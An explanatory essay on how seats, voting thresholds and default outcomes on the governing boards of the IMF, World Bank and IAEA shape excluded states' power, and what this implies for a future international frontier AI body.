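# Governing boards that give excluded states seats beside privileged members, and what such seats could do in a frontier AI body

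## What a seat on a governing board can do

An international organisation usually has an assembly of all member states and a much smaller governing board, which runs the organisation between the assembly's meetings. In some organisations, a few privileged members hold what the organisation exists to govern or distribute, such as nuclear technology, deep-sea mining technology or donor money. The other members lack it, but they ask for board seats because the board's decisions bind or affect them too. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) describes a recurring dispute over votes in such bodies, in which rich states demand more power because they pay more and poor states appeal to sovereign equality. Plans for an international AI body have revived this dispute since 2023. The value of a seat depends on the rules around it, especially those on voting, the agenda and what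 happens when the board cannot agree.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems available, and in late 2026 the companies that build them are almost entirely in two frontier states, the United States and China. Chan and Tang (2026), in *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*, name France, home of the company Mistral, among the most ambitious developers after those two, and report that Britain and Germany have no powerful frontier models of their own. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Britain and Hong Kong. (The index's web page, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, gives 59 and 35 for the two leaders.) Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that the best freely downloadable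 Chinese model was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. All other states are excluded states, meaning that they lack the technology, though they may belong to the body that governs it and some of them are rich. They also do not control their own access to frontier models. According to Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, governments increasingly want a say in when these models are released and who may use them. Two Carnegie Endowment researchers told Chan and Tang that the access of countries such as Britain and Germany "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing".

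### Why there is a board, and how states get onto it

A body of 150 or more governments cannot meet every time a loan or an inspection report needs approval. Annoni (2018) describes the usual division of labour, in which the full assembly meets perhaps once a year and sets common standards, while a restricted executive body takes decisions at shorter notice. Martinez-Diaz, in *Executive Boards in International Organizations*, compared the board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) with those of eleven other organisations. He found that many of the most important organisations have both an assembly and a board, with a chief executive and staff below the board.

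Small boards also decide better, up to a point. The experts on company boards whom Martinez-Diaz cites recommend no more than ten members and set an upper limit of twelve, because in a larger group discussion gets worse and members start leaving the work to each other. International boards are much larger, with 24 directors at the IMF when he wrote and 35 members on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They are this large because every seat cut leaves more governments without a voice of their own. Martinez-Diaz doubts that any single board can both set strategy well and serve as a good forum, because a forum needs many members and strategy is better set by a few.

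A *designated seat* goes to a state for its technological standing or its contribution, without an election. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board reserves seats for the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". A state keeps its seat as long as it keeps its standing, so its diplomats can build up years of experience with the issues before the board.

A *regional seat* belongs to one geographical group, such as Africa or Latin America, which fills it by election or rotation. The region keeps the seat, but the state holding it changes, and each new holder has to learn the board's work. Each holder casts its own vote as it chooses.

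In a *constituency*, several states share one seat and speak through one representative. Some funds also give constituencies to charities or companies. This is the only one of these arrangements that can represent a whole membership on a small board, though it does so indirectly. Martinez-Diaz notes that the larger the group, the less time the representative has to consult each member and the harder it is to represent all their interests. When members of a constituency disagree, those in the minority may hear their own representative argue for the other side.

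### Veto, delay and comment

Two states on the same board can have very different powers. The strongest is a *veto*, which lets a state block a decision permanently. Similarly, when two people own a house together, neither can sell it without the other's signature, however long they wait.

*Delaying power* lets a member hold up a decision for a limited time, after which it can pass. A tenant with two months' notice cannot keep the flat against the landlord's wishes, but can stay for those two months, which may be long enough to find another flat or reach a deal with the landlord.

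A *comment-only seat* lets its holder attend meetings, receive the papers and speak, but not vote. The holder is in roughly the same position as a resident who speaks at a town's public hearing on a new road. The councillors may learn something from the resident that changes their minds, but only they vote on the road.

A veto has value even if its holder never uses it. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* argues that blocking rights let even weak states credibly threaten to stop a decision and ask powerful states for concessions. The value of a delay depends on how fast the matter moves. Ninety days matter little for a dam that will stand for a century, but in frontier AI they are about as long as the lag Raschka measured between the best closed models and the best downloadable one.

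### How many refusals stop a decision

Few boards give one state a veto. More commonly any group of members can block if it is large enough, and simple arithmetic gives the size. Let members cast *n* votes, and let a proposal need *q* of them to pass. If *r* members refuse, *n* − *r* votes remain in favour, and the proposal fails as soon as *n* − *r* is smaller than *q*. The smallest number of refusals for which that is true is the *blocking minority*:

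blocking minority = *n* − *q* + 1

On a board of 35 where everyone votes, a proposal that needs a simple majority must get 18 votes, so 18 votes against will block it (35 − 18 + 1). A proposal that needs two-thirds must get 24, since two-thirds of 35 is a little over 23, so 12 votes against will block it (35 − 24 + 1). Twelve states that vote together can therefore block any proposal that needs two-thirds, but cannot on their own block one that needs only a simple majority.

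Members who want to block a proposal have to vote against it together, because many boards, including the IAEA's, count only members "present and voting", which excludes abstentions. Suppose twelve members of the IAEA's 35-member board dislike a proposal that needs a two-thirds majority. If all twelve vote no, the proposal needs 24 votes and its 23 supporters fall one short. If two of the twelve abstain to avoid offending a donor, only 33 votes count, the proposal needs 22, and it passes with 23.

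Other rules fix *q* in advance. A United Nations Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen however many members abstain, so an abstention helps to block it. A resolution fails if seven of the ten elected members abstain or vote against it, even if all five permanent members want it. Where votes are weighted, as at the IMF, the formula counts votes rather than states, and one member with a large share of the votes may be able to block a decision alone.

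Raising *q* protects minorities but makes every decision harder to reach. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, survey the major voting systems and find all of them controversial and unsatisfactory in some way. They attribute this less to the selfishness of great powers than to the unsolved problem of designing a body that can decide efficiently while protecting its members' legitimate interests.

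### Consensus and voting by groups

Many international bodies rarely count votes and instead decide by *consensus*, a term with no single fixed meaning. Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, quotes the World Trade Organization's strict version, under which a decision stands if no member present formally objects, so silence and abstention don't block it. In the formula, the blocking minority is then one, but that state has to object openly in front of governments whose loans or technology it may soon need.

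How strong the objection is depends on whether members can vote if consensus fails. If the charter allows the chair to call a vote after talks fail, members bargain in what Payton calls "the shadow of the vote", because everybody can work out who would win. A lone objector can then only delay a decision. At the conference that negotiated the law of the sea, a 1974 agreement barred votes on matters of substance until members had exhausted all efforts at consensus. Members first had to decide by a two-thirds majority that those efforts had failed, and only then could they vote on the text. The majority could still outvote the minority, but only after trying to accommodate it. Payton argues that states which expect to be in the voting minority will press for consensus, whether or not they are major powers. A frontier state facing a large majority of excluded states would have as much reason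 to want consensus as a small state facing a few large donors.

Under *voting by groups*, the board's members are divided into defined groups, and a decision needs enough support inside each of them. Bräuninger, in *When Simple Voting Doesn't Work*, considers the version that requires a simple majority in every group. This can make a blocking minority very small. On a board of 35 that decides by simple majority, 18 refusals are needed to block a decision. If five of those seats form a group with its own vote, three refusals within the group are enough, however the other 30 members vote.

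Bräuninger's analysis also shows whom the rule protects. He treats each disputed issue as one dimension of a space and each state's favourite policy as a point in it, and assumes that a state prefers the proposal nearer its point. For *k* groups, each with an odd number of members, he proves that the proposals no winning coalition can overturn, if there are any, lie within at most *k* − 1 dimensions. For two groups, this is a line between them. The groups bargain over the issue that divides them, since neither can outvote the other, and majorities within the groups settle the rest. A group vote for excluded states would therefore protect them as a body on the issue that sets them apart from the privileged members, but it would not help a small island state that disagrees with the rest of its own group.

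Bräuninger accepts that this rule makes stalemate more likely. He considers the rule worth that risk when the groups have clearly different interests and the organisation needs all of them to function, because members are more likely to carry out a decision that every necessary group has accepted.

### When the board fails to decide

Who gains from blocking a decision depends on the *default outcome*, which is what happens when the board reaches no decision. For example, twelve excluded states on a board of 35 with a two-thirds rule might all want to stop the release of a new AI model. If the treaty forbids release without the board's permission, their twelve refusals are enough to prevent it. If the treaty instead lets companies release models unless the board orders a halt, the twelve states need twelve more votes to stop the release, and any twelve members who support the release can block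 the halt.

| What the board votes on | Votes needed out of 35 | Refusals that block | Result of a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to release, simple majority | 18 | 18 | The model stays unreleased |
| Permission to release, two-thirds | 24 | 12 | The model stays unreleased |
| Order to halt a release, simple majority | 18 | 18 | The release goes ahead |
| Order to halt a release, two-thirds | 24 | 12 | The release goes ahead |

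A blocked vote leaves the default in place, so an activity that needs the board's permission stays stopped, while one that is allowed until the board halts it continues. A higher voting threshold therefore helps whichever side prefers the default, and excluded states that campaign for a two-thirds rule without checking the default may be helping their opponents. Treaty drafters can also set a deadline, so that a request counts as approved if the board has not rejected it within, say, sixty days. Withholding approval then delays the request for sixty days but no longer vetoes it.

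Governments have reason to consider all this when they choose a voting rule. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) set out to explain why several industrialised countries rejected the 1982 law of the sea convention. They derived 149 states' preferences for different decision rules from the policies each state wanted, how each rule works, and where the status quo lay.

### Four questions for every board

The same four questions apply to each board from Bretton Woods to the AI plans.

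The question *Who sits?* covers the number of seats, how states fill them, and how many go to excluded states. It is the easiest of the four questions to answer, but the answer is of little use without the other three.

A member can block only the decisions that the board takes. A government may keep a subject out of the treaty, or the staff or a committee may settle it before the board meets. The kind of decision also matters. *The Decision-Making Process* (1995), an article on the seabed authority, distinguishes bodies that pass recommendations from bodies that make law or grant exclusive rights, and says that their voting rules may or even must differ. States are far more willing to give others a vote on recommendations, since they can ignore them.

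The formula gives the number of votes needed to block a decision, based on the voting rule, the default outcome, and any group votes or custom of consensus.

A privileged member that loses a vote can disregard the decision, withhold its contribution, move the matter to another body where it has the votes, or leave and take its technology or money with it. Nobody can force a sovereign country to follow an international organisation's decision. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* builds a model on this fact and finds that unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions, which helps to explain why so many organisations use it. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans examined organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found exit clauses more common in those that decide by majority or weighted vote than in those that require unanimity. They explain the clause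 as insurance for weak states against later changes of policy, but privileged members can use it too.

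## One director for many countries: the IMF and World Bank since 1944

The constituency seat dates from July 1944, when delegates at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, drew up the Articles of Agreement of the IMF ("the Fund") and the World Bank. The Fund lends to governments short of foreign currency, and the Bank lends for development. Both depended on money from a few rich countries and gave those countries more votes. Each Fund member pays in a *quota* and receives the same number of basic votes as every other member, plus further votes in proportion to its quota. The Bank uses the same system, with shares in place of quotas.

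Basic votes protected small states, but their share of the total fell for decades. They began at 11.3 percent of the Fund's votes, according to Leech and Leech's *Voting Power in the Bretton Woods Institutions*. In 2003 each of the 184 members still had its original 250 basic votes, which together made 46,000 of about 2.17 million votes, or 2.1 percent. A reform package the IMF proposed in 2008 raised the number of basic votes and fixed their share of the total, so that growing quotas could no longer reduce it. At the Bank that share is 5.55 percent, according to the World Bank's *IBRD Voting Power*.

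High-income countries hold 70 percent of the Fund's votes, according to Druschke and Nievas (2026) in *The Global Democratic Deficit*. Whether that is too much depends on the measure. Nordquist and Christoph (2024) point out in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions* that poorer countries have a larger share of the votes than of world GDP. But Druschke and Nievas calculate that voting power costs low-income countries 26 times as much relative to their GDP.

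### How a group gets a director

Every member of the Fund casts its own votes in its assembly, the Board of Governors, but most have never done so on the smaller Executive Board, which does the daily work. The original Articles let the five members with the largest quotas appoint one director each. The other American republics elected two, and the remaining members elected five.

In that last ballot, each government had to give all its votes to one candidate, who needed at least 19 percent of the eligible votes to win. If seats were still empty, supporters whose votes had pushed a winner above 20 percent voted again for another candidate. Filling five seats at 19 to 20 percent each took nearly all the votes, so governments had to form five blocs of similar voting weight, and a small state that wanted a director had to find partners.

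A 2016 amendment ended the appointment of directors, and members now elect all of them. This changed little for the largest shareholders, because each can still elect a director alone. The appendices to the Fund's annual report (IMF 2025) list seven countries with their own director as of April 2025: the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, Britain and Saudi Arabia. The other 18 directors each represent a group of countries. The smallest group is Russia and Syria, and the largest has 17 African states. Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela took no part in the 2024 election, so no director casts their votes.

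Legally, a constituency is just the members that voted for the same director. Governments decide among themselves how to group, mostly by rough geography, and a country can change constituencies. Somalia, for example, shared a director with 22 other African states until October 2024 and then joined a mostly Arab group.

Groups also choose their directors in different ways. Where one member is much larger than the rest, it usually keeps the post. In other groups the post rotates, sometimes only among the two or three largest members. Leech and Leech mention a Middle Eastern group that held an open election among candidates from different countries. A group can also elect different people at the two institutions. Argentina and its five partners, for example, have one director at the Bank and another at the Fund (Development Committee, 2026).

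Once elected, the director holds the votes of every member that voted for them. If a member's quota changes between elections, the director's total changes too, under a 1947 decision in the IMF's *Adjustment of Quota and Voting Power*. The director cannot split these votes, which "shall be cast as a unit" under the Articles, as reprinted in an Indonesian presidential regulation, *Peraturan Presiden No 89 Tahun 2012* (2012). If eleven members of a group favour a loan and the director votes no, the votes of all eleven count against it. The environment fund and the Global Fund later built boards from constituencies too, with different voting rules.

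### Canada and its eleven partners

Canada shares a director with Ireland and ten Caribbean states. Their votes in April 2025 were as follows.

| Member | Votes | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 111,691 | 65.7% |
| Ireland | 35,951 | 21.2% |
| Jamaica | 5,281 | 3.1% |
| Nine other Caribbean states | 17,039 | 10.0% |
| Whole group | 169,962 | 100% |

The group's director casts 3.37 percent of the Fund's votes on the Executive Board, and Canada alone holds 2.2 percent. A majority within the group takes 84,982 votes. Canada has more than that, and the other eleven members have 58,271 combined, so Canada can win a majority vote even if all of them oppose it.

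This matters most when the group has to replace a director. If the post falls vacant more than ninety days before the term ends, the Articles require the group to elect a successor by a majority of the votes cast. The Canadian group's director left on 3 November 2024, two days after the new term began, and the post was still vacant the following April. Canada could have filled it in a contested election even if all its partners had objected.

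In April 2025, four other groups had a member with a majority of the group's votes: Russia (96.7 percent), India (86.3), Italy (73.2) and Brazil (72.4). Including Canada's partners, 30 states have votes that can never change the result inside their own group. These shares have probably changed little since, because some members had still not consented to the next general increase in quotas by May 2026, when the Board extended the deadline again (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026).

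### Measuring power in two stages

A member can be powerless even when no single member has a majority. Leech and Leech give an example from the European Economic Community of 1958 to 1972. Luxembourg had one vote, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and France, Italy and West Germany, the three largest members, had four each. A decision needed twelve votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the others cast exactly eleven votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

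To measure such effects, Leech and Leech use the Penrose index. It takes every possible combination of yes and no votes by the other members and counts those in which one member's vote decides the outcome. With *n* members there are 2^(*n*−1) combinations, so

power = number of combinations in which the member is decisive ÷ 2^(*n*−1)

In the European case Belgium was decisive in 6 of 32 combinations, West Germany in 10 and Luxembourg in none.

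For a state in a constituency, the calculation has two stages. The state must first be able to change its group's position, and the group's director must then be able to change the board's decision. Leech and Leech multiply the two:

power in the institution = power inside the group × power of the group's director on the board

They applied this to the votes of 2003, assuming that each group decided by simple majority. Sweden was decisive in 92 of the 128 combinations in the Nordic and Baltic group, which gave it an index of 0.719. The group's director had an index of 0.0999 on the Fund's board, so Sweden's final figure was 0.0718, against 0.0397 in the assembly, where it voted for itself. Belgium and the Netherlands gained even more. Canada, which had complete control of its group, gained almost nothing, with 0.1056 against 0.1054. Its partners had an index of zero within the group, so their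 final figures were also zero, however much weight the director had on the board.

In all, 41 members, or 22 percent of the membership, came out with no power. Most belonged to groups in which one country held a majority of the votes: Italy, Canada, Switzerland, Brazil or India. Leech and Leech call these countries "dictators". The other six were Estonia and five Central American countries. The Central American countries shared a group with Spain, Mexico and Venezuela, where any two of those three had a majority and none could reach one with only the Central American votes. Estonia's 902 votes could never change the outcome in the Nordic and Baltic group.

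Small changes can undo such results. Venezuela has since left the group that includes Spain and Mexico, and Colombia has joined it. On 2025 votes, Mexico and Colombia combined are 1,745 votes short of a majority, and any one of the group's four Central American states can make up the difference. Each of those four is now decisive in 2 of the 64 possible combinations of the other members. Estonia can also tip its group by voting with Denmark, Norway and Iceland, and Switzerland's share of its group's votes has fallen to 40 percent.

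The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely and ignores what governments want. The zeros follow from arithmetic and would hold without that assumption. But they depend on the group voting, which the Articles do not require before the director acts. Leech and Leech acknowledge that their two-stage scenario is stylised. In practice, a director who ignores the group may leave even its larger members with little say until the next election.

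### What small members get from a large partner

The argument for mixed groups is that small members have very few votes on their own. The ten Caribbean states in Canada's group together hold 0.44 percent of the Fund's votes. If they had their own director, nobody could overrule them on what that director said, but the director would cast almost no votes. Through Canada's director, they have a chance to influence how 3.37 percent of the votes are cast.

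According to Leo Van Houtven's 2002 account of the Fund's governance, which Leech and Leech quote, a director whose member countries disagree can put their differing views on record, and can also abstain or object. Van Houtven credits the system with a "tempering impact" on decisions. A director who has to explain one position to both lenders and borrowers may well look for a compromise before the board meets, and a small state can make its case then without needing any votes.

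Small members can also threaten to leave their group. If the ten Caribbean states joined another, Canada's seat would drop from the 12th largest on the board to the 17th. But Canada would still outvote Ireland, so the threat is modest.

Leech and Leech, however, cite commentators who found that directors tend to put their own country first and to regard other members' attempts to take part as "interference". In groups that mixed industrial and developing countries, the director always came from an industrial one. Whether small members are heard therefore depends heavily on the director's goodwill, and they have few ways to make the director listen.

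### A third chair for sub-Saharan Africa

Until 2024 two IMF directors represented 46 African states, 23 each. The Fund's ministerial committee called for better representation at its 2023 meeting in Marrakech, and the governors approved a 25th seat in July 2024. Business Today NG's *IMF Expands Executive Board To 25* (2024) reports that members completed the election that October. The third African director took office on 1 November.

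The new seat gave the 45 countries no additional votes, and their three directors hold 1.83, 1.40 and 1.40 percent of the Fund's total. The groups are now smaller, with 14, 14 and 17 members, so each director has fewer governments to consult. The region also has a third speaker in debates, though how much influence a speaker has is disputed. The Fund's representatives stress that the board normally decides by consensus, but Leech and Leech cite the political scientist Ngaire Woods, who questioned this in 2001. By this account, somebody keeps an informal tally of the votes behind each speaker, and the board treats consensus as reached once the tally meets the required majority.

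Smaller groups also gave their largest members a bigger share of the group's votes. Based on 2025 voting power, South Africa would have had 21 percent of the votes in the old English-speaking group and Nigeria 17 percent. They are now in separate groups, where South Africa has 35 percent and Nigeria 37 percent.

Enlarging the board required 85 percent of total voting power, as Citi Newsroom (2024) reported. The United States, with 16.49 percent, could have blocked it alone. The seat is also not guaranteed, because the board's default size is still 20, according to an IMF paper on the 2022 election, and the extra seats depend on the governors' decisions. The Diriyah Guiding Principles, which the IMF (2026) published in April, offer some political protection. They take the 2025 board as the baseline for any reform and call for protecting the representation of the poorest members. The board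 still had 25 directors in late November 2026.

By then Angola had taken over one of the African seats from Mozambique, for a two-year term that began in November. allAfrica's *Angola* (2026) reported that the group's governors made the decision in Bangkok. Mozambique has 4 percent of the group's votes and Angola just under 10 percent. A voting-power index would give both much less influence than South Africa, but rotation put each of them in charge of the whole group's vote.

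## Who sits on the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, 1955 to 2026

The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Its assembly, the General Conference, meets once a year. Each member of its Board of Governors has one vote, unlike on the IMF's Executive Board, where a poor country has few votes because its quota is small. Governments have therefore argued mostly about who gets a seat on the IAEA's board. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces that dispute through the agency's archives.

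### The bargain of 1955–56

The United States drafted the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, with seven other governments and sent it to the Soviet Union in July 1955. Under the draft, ten of the Board's 16 seats would go to the states that contributed or produced the most nuclear material and technical help, and the General Conference would elect the other six members. Israel complained that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method".

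Developing countries objected more to the number of reserved seats. Burma warned of a "monopoly", and Egypt wanted any country that claimed superiority in atomic energy to prove it. When twelve governments met in Washington in early 1956 to revise the draft, India's delegate predicted that a few industrially advanced countries would dominate the Board, creating "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Belgium, then a leading uranium producer, argued that producers should have seats as a right, since without producers "there would be no Agency".

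The twelve settled on a Board of 23. The outgoing Board would designate thirteen members each year, and the General Conference would elect the other ten for two-year terms. The Statute divided the world into eight areas. Two were in the Americas (North and Latin) and two in Europe (Western and Eastern). Africa shared one with the Middle East, and the other three were the Far East, South Asia, and Southeast Asia with the Pacific. If none of the five most advanced states came from an area, that area's most advanced member got a designated seat.

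| Basis of the seat | Seats | Members of the first Board, 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Designated: the five most advanced in atomic technology | 5 | Canada, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States |
| Designated: the most advanced in each remaining area | 5 | Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa |
| Designated: producers of uranium and other source materials | 2 | Czechoslovakia, Portugal |
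| Designated: supplier of technical assistance | 1 | Sweden |
| Elected by the General Conference | 10 | Argentina, Egypt, Guatemala, Indonesia, Italy, Pakistan, Peru, Romania, South Korea, Turkey |

Designated members outnumbered elected ones by 13 to 10, but they were not all rich or Western. India was the first to propose a list of eight areas, which made South Asia a separate area with India as its most advanced member. India, which had warned of colonialism, therefore left the talks with a designated seat.

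In the autumn of 1956, 86 states met in New York to approve the Statute. The Philippines proposed making the three seats for producers and suppliers elected, but did not press for a vote. Most of the governments that had negotiated in Washington were reluctant to reopen what they called a "delicate balance", and the formula did not change.

### Ghana and Tunisia: seats without a vote

Seven of the ten elected seats belonged to particular areas. The other three "floated", so candidates from any area could win them. African and Middle Eastern states wanted a guarantee of two elected seats, but the New York conference did not adopt it. According to South Africa's delegate, the Washington negotiators had an unwritten understanding that one floating seat would go to Africa and the Middle East and two to Latin America. Not every government had committed to this.

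Guatemala, Peru and Turkey won the three floating seats at the first election, in 1957. Morocco lost, which left Egypt with the only elected seat for Africa and the Middle East. In 1961 the General Conference approved an amendment by acclamation that added two elected seats and guaranteed three to Africa and the Middle East. At the same session, the Conference again failed to elect an African candidate, which India's governor called "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly".

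The new seats could not be filled immediately, because an amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of the agency's members accept it. Britain therefore proposed that two African states take part in the Board's work with every right of a member except the vote. Some governors called this "second-class membership", but none voted against it. Ghana and Tunisia took up the offer in September 1962, just after the General Conference had again elected no African country.

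These seats allowed their holders only to comment, and Africa got its votes from the amendment, not from them. The amendment, which the General Conference had approved before Britain made its proposal, took effect in February 1963. The Board that September included Congo and Morocco. Ghana later became a full member, and its ambassador has since chaired the Board.

### From 25 seats to 34

Designated members still held 13 of the 25 seats on the enlarged Board of 1963. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in July 1968, required parties without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's inspections on their territory but placed no such duty on the nuclear-weapon states. Excluded states could now argue that they needed seats because the Board would oversee the inspectors they had to admit. That same year, a United Nations conference of states without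 nuclear weapons asked for a broader Board with more developing countries on it.

A committee of the Board had eight rival proposals by February 1970. Pakistan argued that if any states were to have permanent seats, only the nuclear-weapon states could claim them. Belgium wanted to base seats on installed nuclear power capacity and the ability to produce and process nuclear fuel. The United States acknowledged that the existing designated seats already gave the Board "11 de facto permanent members".

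No proposal won general agreement, so the Board sent five to the General Conference without a recommendation. The Conference adopted the Western-backed text by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions, and it took effect in June 1973. It abolished the special seats for uranium producers and suppliers of technical help, made Africa a separate area, and grouped the Middle East with South Asia. Designated seats fell from 13 to 12 and elected seats rose from 12 to 22, which gave elected members a majority for the first time.

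The amendment also gave more seats to states with advanced technology, raising the number of "most advanced" members from five to nine. By September 1973, Italy and West Germany had designated seats. Czechoslovakia had complained that the text gave Western Europe too large a share of the permanent seats, but the Soviet Union and its allies did not have the votes to block the amendment.

### China's seat and the African and Asian request

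In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan asked for five more elected seats, three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia. Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members, or 23 percent, but only 15 percent of the Board's seats. Pakistan calculated that a member in either area waited more than nine years on average for a turn on the Board, compared with less than six elsewhere.

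The United States replied that technological standing and financial support for the agency should count alongside geography. Niger's delegate found it absurd that regions with the main uranium producers could not make themselves heard. Bangladesh's delegate said that the Americans "had discovered a new definition of equitable geographical distribution".

In 1978 the sponsors cut their request to one extra seat for each area, but even that failed to win consensus. Year after year, the General Conference then asked the Board to consult further. By 1981 the United States and Canada were openly saying that the Board did not need to grow, since it was already one of the largest of its kind in the United Nations system. When some governments insisted that any increase needed unanimity, Senegal's delegate reminded them that the General Conference had adopted the previous enlargement by a vote.

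The People's Republic of China joined the agency in 1984. The Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to recommend an amendment that would add a designated seat by raising the number of "most advanced" members from nine to ten. China took its seat the same year, although the amendment took effect in 1989 (according to the IAEA's legal office) or 1990 (according to Mayhew). Canada then questioned whether it was proper to reopen the matter of elected seats so soon after the Board had agreed to add a seat for China.

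China had a strong claim under the existing rules, as a nuclear-armed state with an advanced programme. But governments that had called the Board too large for two more African and Asian members quickly agreed to enlarge it for China, which weakens their argument about size. The arithmetic of voting better explains their opposition to the African and Asian seats.

### The blocking third

In 1985 Spain proposed a Board of 44 members. Belgium's governor said the plan might be "the only way out", because it preserved the "blocking third", without which no reform "had any chance of success". He meant a minority large enough to block decisions that need a two-thirds majority, such as the Board's decisions on the budget. Governments that already had such a minority would not agree to a reform that took it away.

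Mayhew does not record which countries made up the third the governor meant, but the seat numbers fit the Western states closely. In 1973 North America and Western Europe, together with Japan and Australia, held 12 of the 34 seats, exactly the number of refusals needed to block a two-thirds decision. Assuming the same countries kept their designated seats, the plans would have affected them as follows.

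| Board | Total seats | Refusals needed to block | Western seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1973 | 34 | 12 | 12 |
| With China, from 1984 | 35 | 12 | 12 |
| With China and one more seat for each of the two areas | 37 | 13 | 12 |
| With China and the five seats requested in 1977 | 40 | 14 | 12 |
| Spain's plan of 1985 | 44 | 15 | 15 |

China's seat left the number of refusals at 12, so the Western states lost nothing by this measure. Even the smaller African and Asian request would have left them one vote short. This explains why Belgium thought a much larger Board had a better chance than a slightly larger one. It does not prove that the Western states refused for that reason, and the Western column includes neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland, which might have voted differently from the rest.

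A group needs about one of every three new seats to keep a third of the votes. Spain's plan therefore gave Western Europe three more designated seats, while giving Africa three more seats and the Middle East and South Asia one or two. The United States objected that the resulting Board of 44 would be harder to chair and slower to reach consensus. As long as privileged members insisted on both a small Board and a third of its votes, excluded states could gain few seats.

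A working group tested six ways of dividing the seats, including by population, number of member states, nuclear power and financial contribution, and reported in 1988 that no single factor was enough. The only concrete result was that states outside the Board could attend its committees on technical assistance and the budget, which the Board could allow without amending the Statute.

### Why the 1999 amendment is not in force

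After 22 years of talks, the General Conference approved an amendment on 1 October 1999 that built on a Japanese proposal. The amendment would expand the Board from 35 members to 43, with 18 designated and 25 elected. Excluded states would have more chances of a seat, but five of the eight new seats would be designated, raising the designated share of the Board from 37 to 42 percent.

Two-thirds of the agency's members must accept the amendment for it to take effect. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) lists 68 acceptances in June 2025, when 120 were needed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* adds Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, bringing the total to 70. As of December 2026, the amendment is still far from taking effect.

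New members make the threshold harder to reach, because it is a share of the total membership. In August 2007, 47 states had accepted the amendment and 96 were needed, so it was 49 short. By June 2025, 68 had accepted it, but 120 were needed, so it was 52 short.

Privileged members are only partly to blame for the amendment not being in force. The United States, Russia, China and India had not accepted it by May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, but France, Britain, Germany, Japan and Canada had done so by 2001. Only ten of the 70 acceptances came from African states. Bangladesh, Egypt and Nigeria, three of the five governments that began the campaign in 1977, have not accepted it either. Accepting the amendment only somewhat improves a government's chance of a seat, and only if fifty others follow. Mayhew reports that some members now also consider the amendment out of date.

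Even with 120 acceptances, the Board would still have to adopt a list that places every member state in one of the eight areas, and the General Conference would have to confirm it. Both votes require 90 percent of those present and voting. If all 35 governors voted, four votes against the list would block it. In the General Conference, the number needed to block it depends on how many states vote. In 2023, 101 states voted for or against a related resolution, and under a 90 percent rule 11 of them could have blocked it.

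The dispute behind this rule is over which area Israel should belong to. In 1998 the Arab members said they could accept any solution that kept Israel out of the Middle East and South Asia area until there was a lasting peace in the region. Japan's text would have required two-thirds of the votes to approve the list. Slovenia proposed raising this to 90 percent and requiring consensus within any area affected by a later change, which gave the Arab states much of the protection they had asked for.

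No official list exists. When Mayhew asked governments whether anybody had a draft, some replied that even the existence of one would be too sensitive, and others that there were several. The Board stays at 35 members until both conditions are met, so a state that prefers the present arrangement can leave the amendment unratified and never has to vote against it.

### States without an area

The Statute ties all 22 elected seats to areas or combinations of areas, and the agency's staff cannot assign a country to an area. The existing members of each area group decide whom to admit and have no duty to admit anybody. A state that no group accepts cannot be elected, so it can join the Board only if it is among the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology.

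There were 17 such "arealess" states in 2023. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Achieves a Significant Diplomatic Breakthrough in the IAEA* (2025) reports that these states also could not nominate candidates to lead the Board or the General Conference, and that they missed the regional consultations that shape many decisions. In September 2023 the General Conference voted 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, to encourage the groups to be flexible, but it could not make them admit any of these states.

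A group of sympathetic governments later suggested that any regional group that had left an application unanswered should lose its nomination for one elected seat, once, and that a state with no regional group could take the seat. The proposal did not win support. It would have given regional groups a reason to answer applications. They otherwise have none, because each new member means more states waiting for the same number of seats.

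In 2009, Kazakhstan began seeking admission to the Far East group, which has one guaranteed elected seat on the Board. *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2025) lists written support from China, Japan, Mongolia and Vietnam. South Korea also promised support, but only if Kazakhstan's entry did not affect South Korea's own status on the Board. Kazakhstan accused South Korea of breaking its commitments and reserved the right to stand for the Board without the group's nomination.

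Just before the General Conference of September 2025, Kazakhstan announced that it would do so, competing with the Philippines, whose turn it apparently was. Some governments feared that the contest would disrupt the session. Under a deal made largely on the conference floor, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan would join the Far East group unless a member objected before the Board met in November. According to Mayhew, Kazakhstan reportedly asked for its name to be decided separately, perhaps so that any country opposed to it would have to say so fairly openly.

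The Philippines got the seat, and on 21 November the agency announced that Kazakhstan had joined the group. A few weeks of threatening to disrupt an election that other states wanted to go smoothly had achieved more for Kazakhstan than sixteen years of requests. But Kazakhstan gained only a place in the queue for a seat, and smaller countries may not be able to make the same threat credibly.

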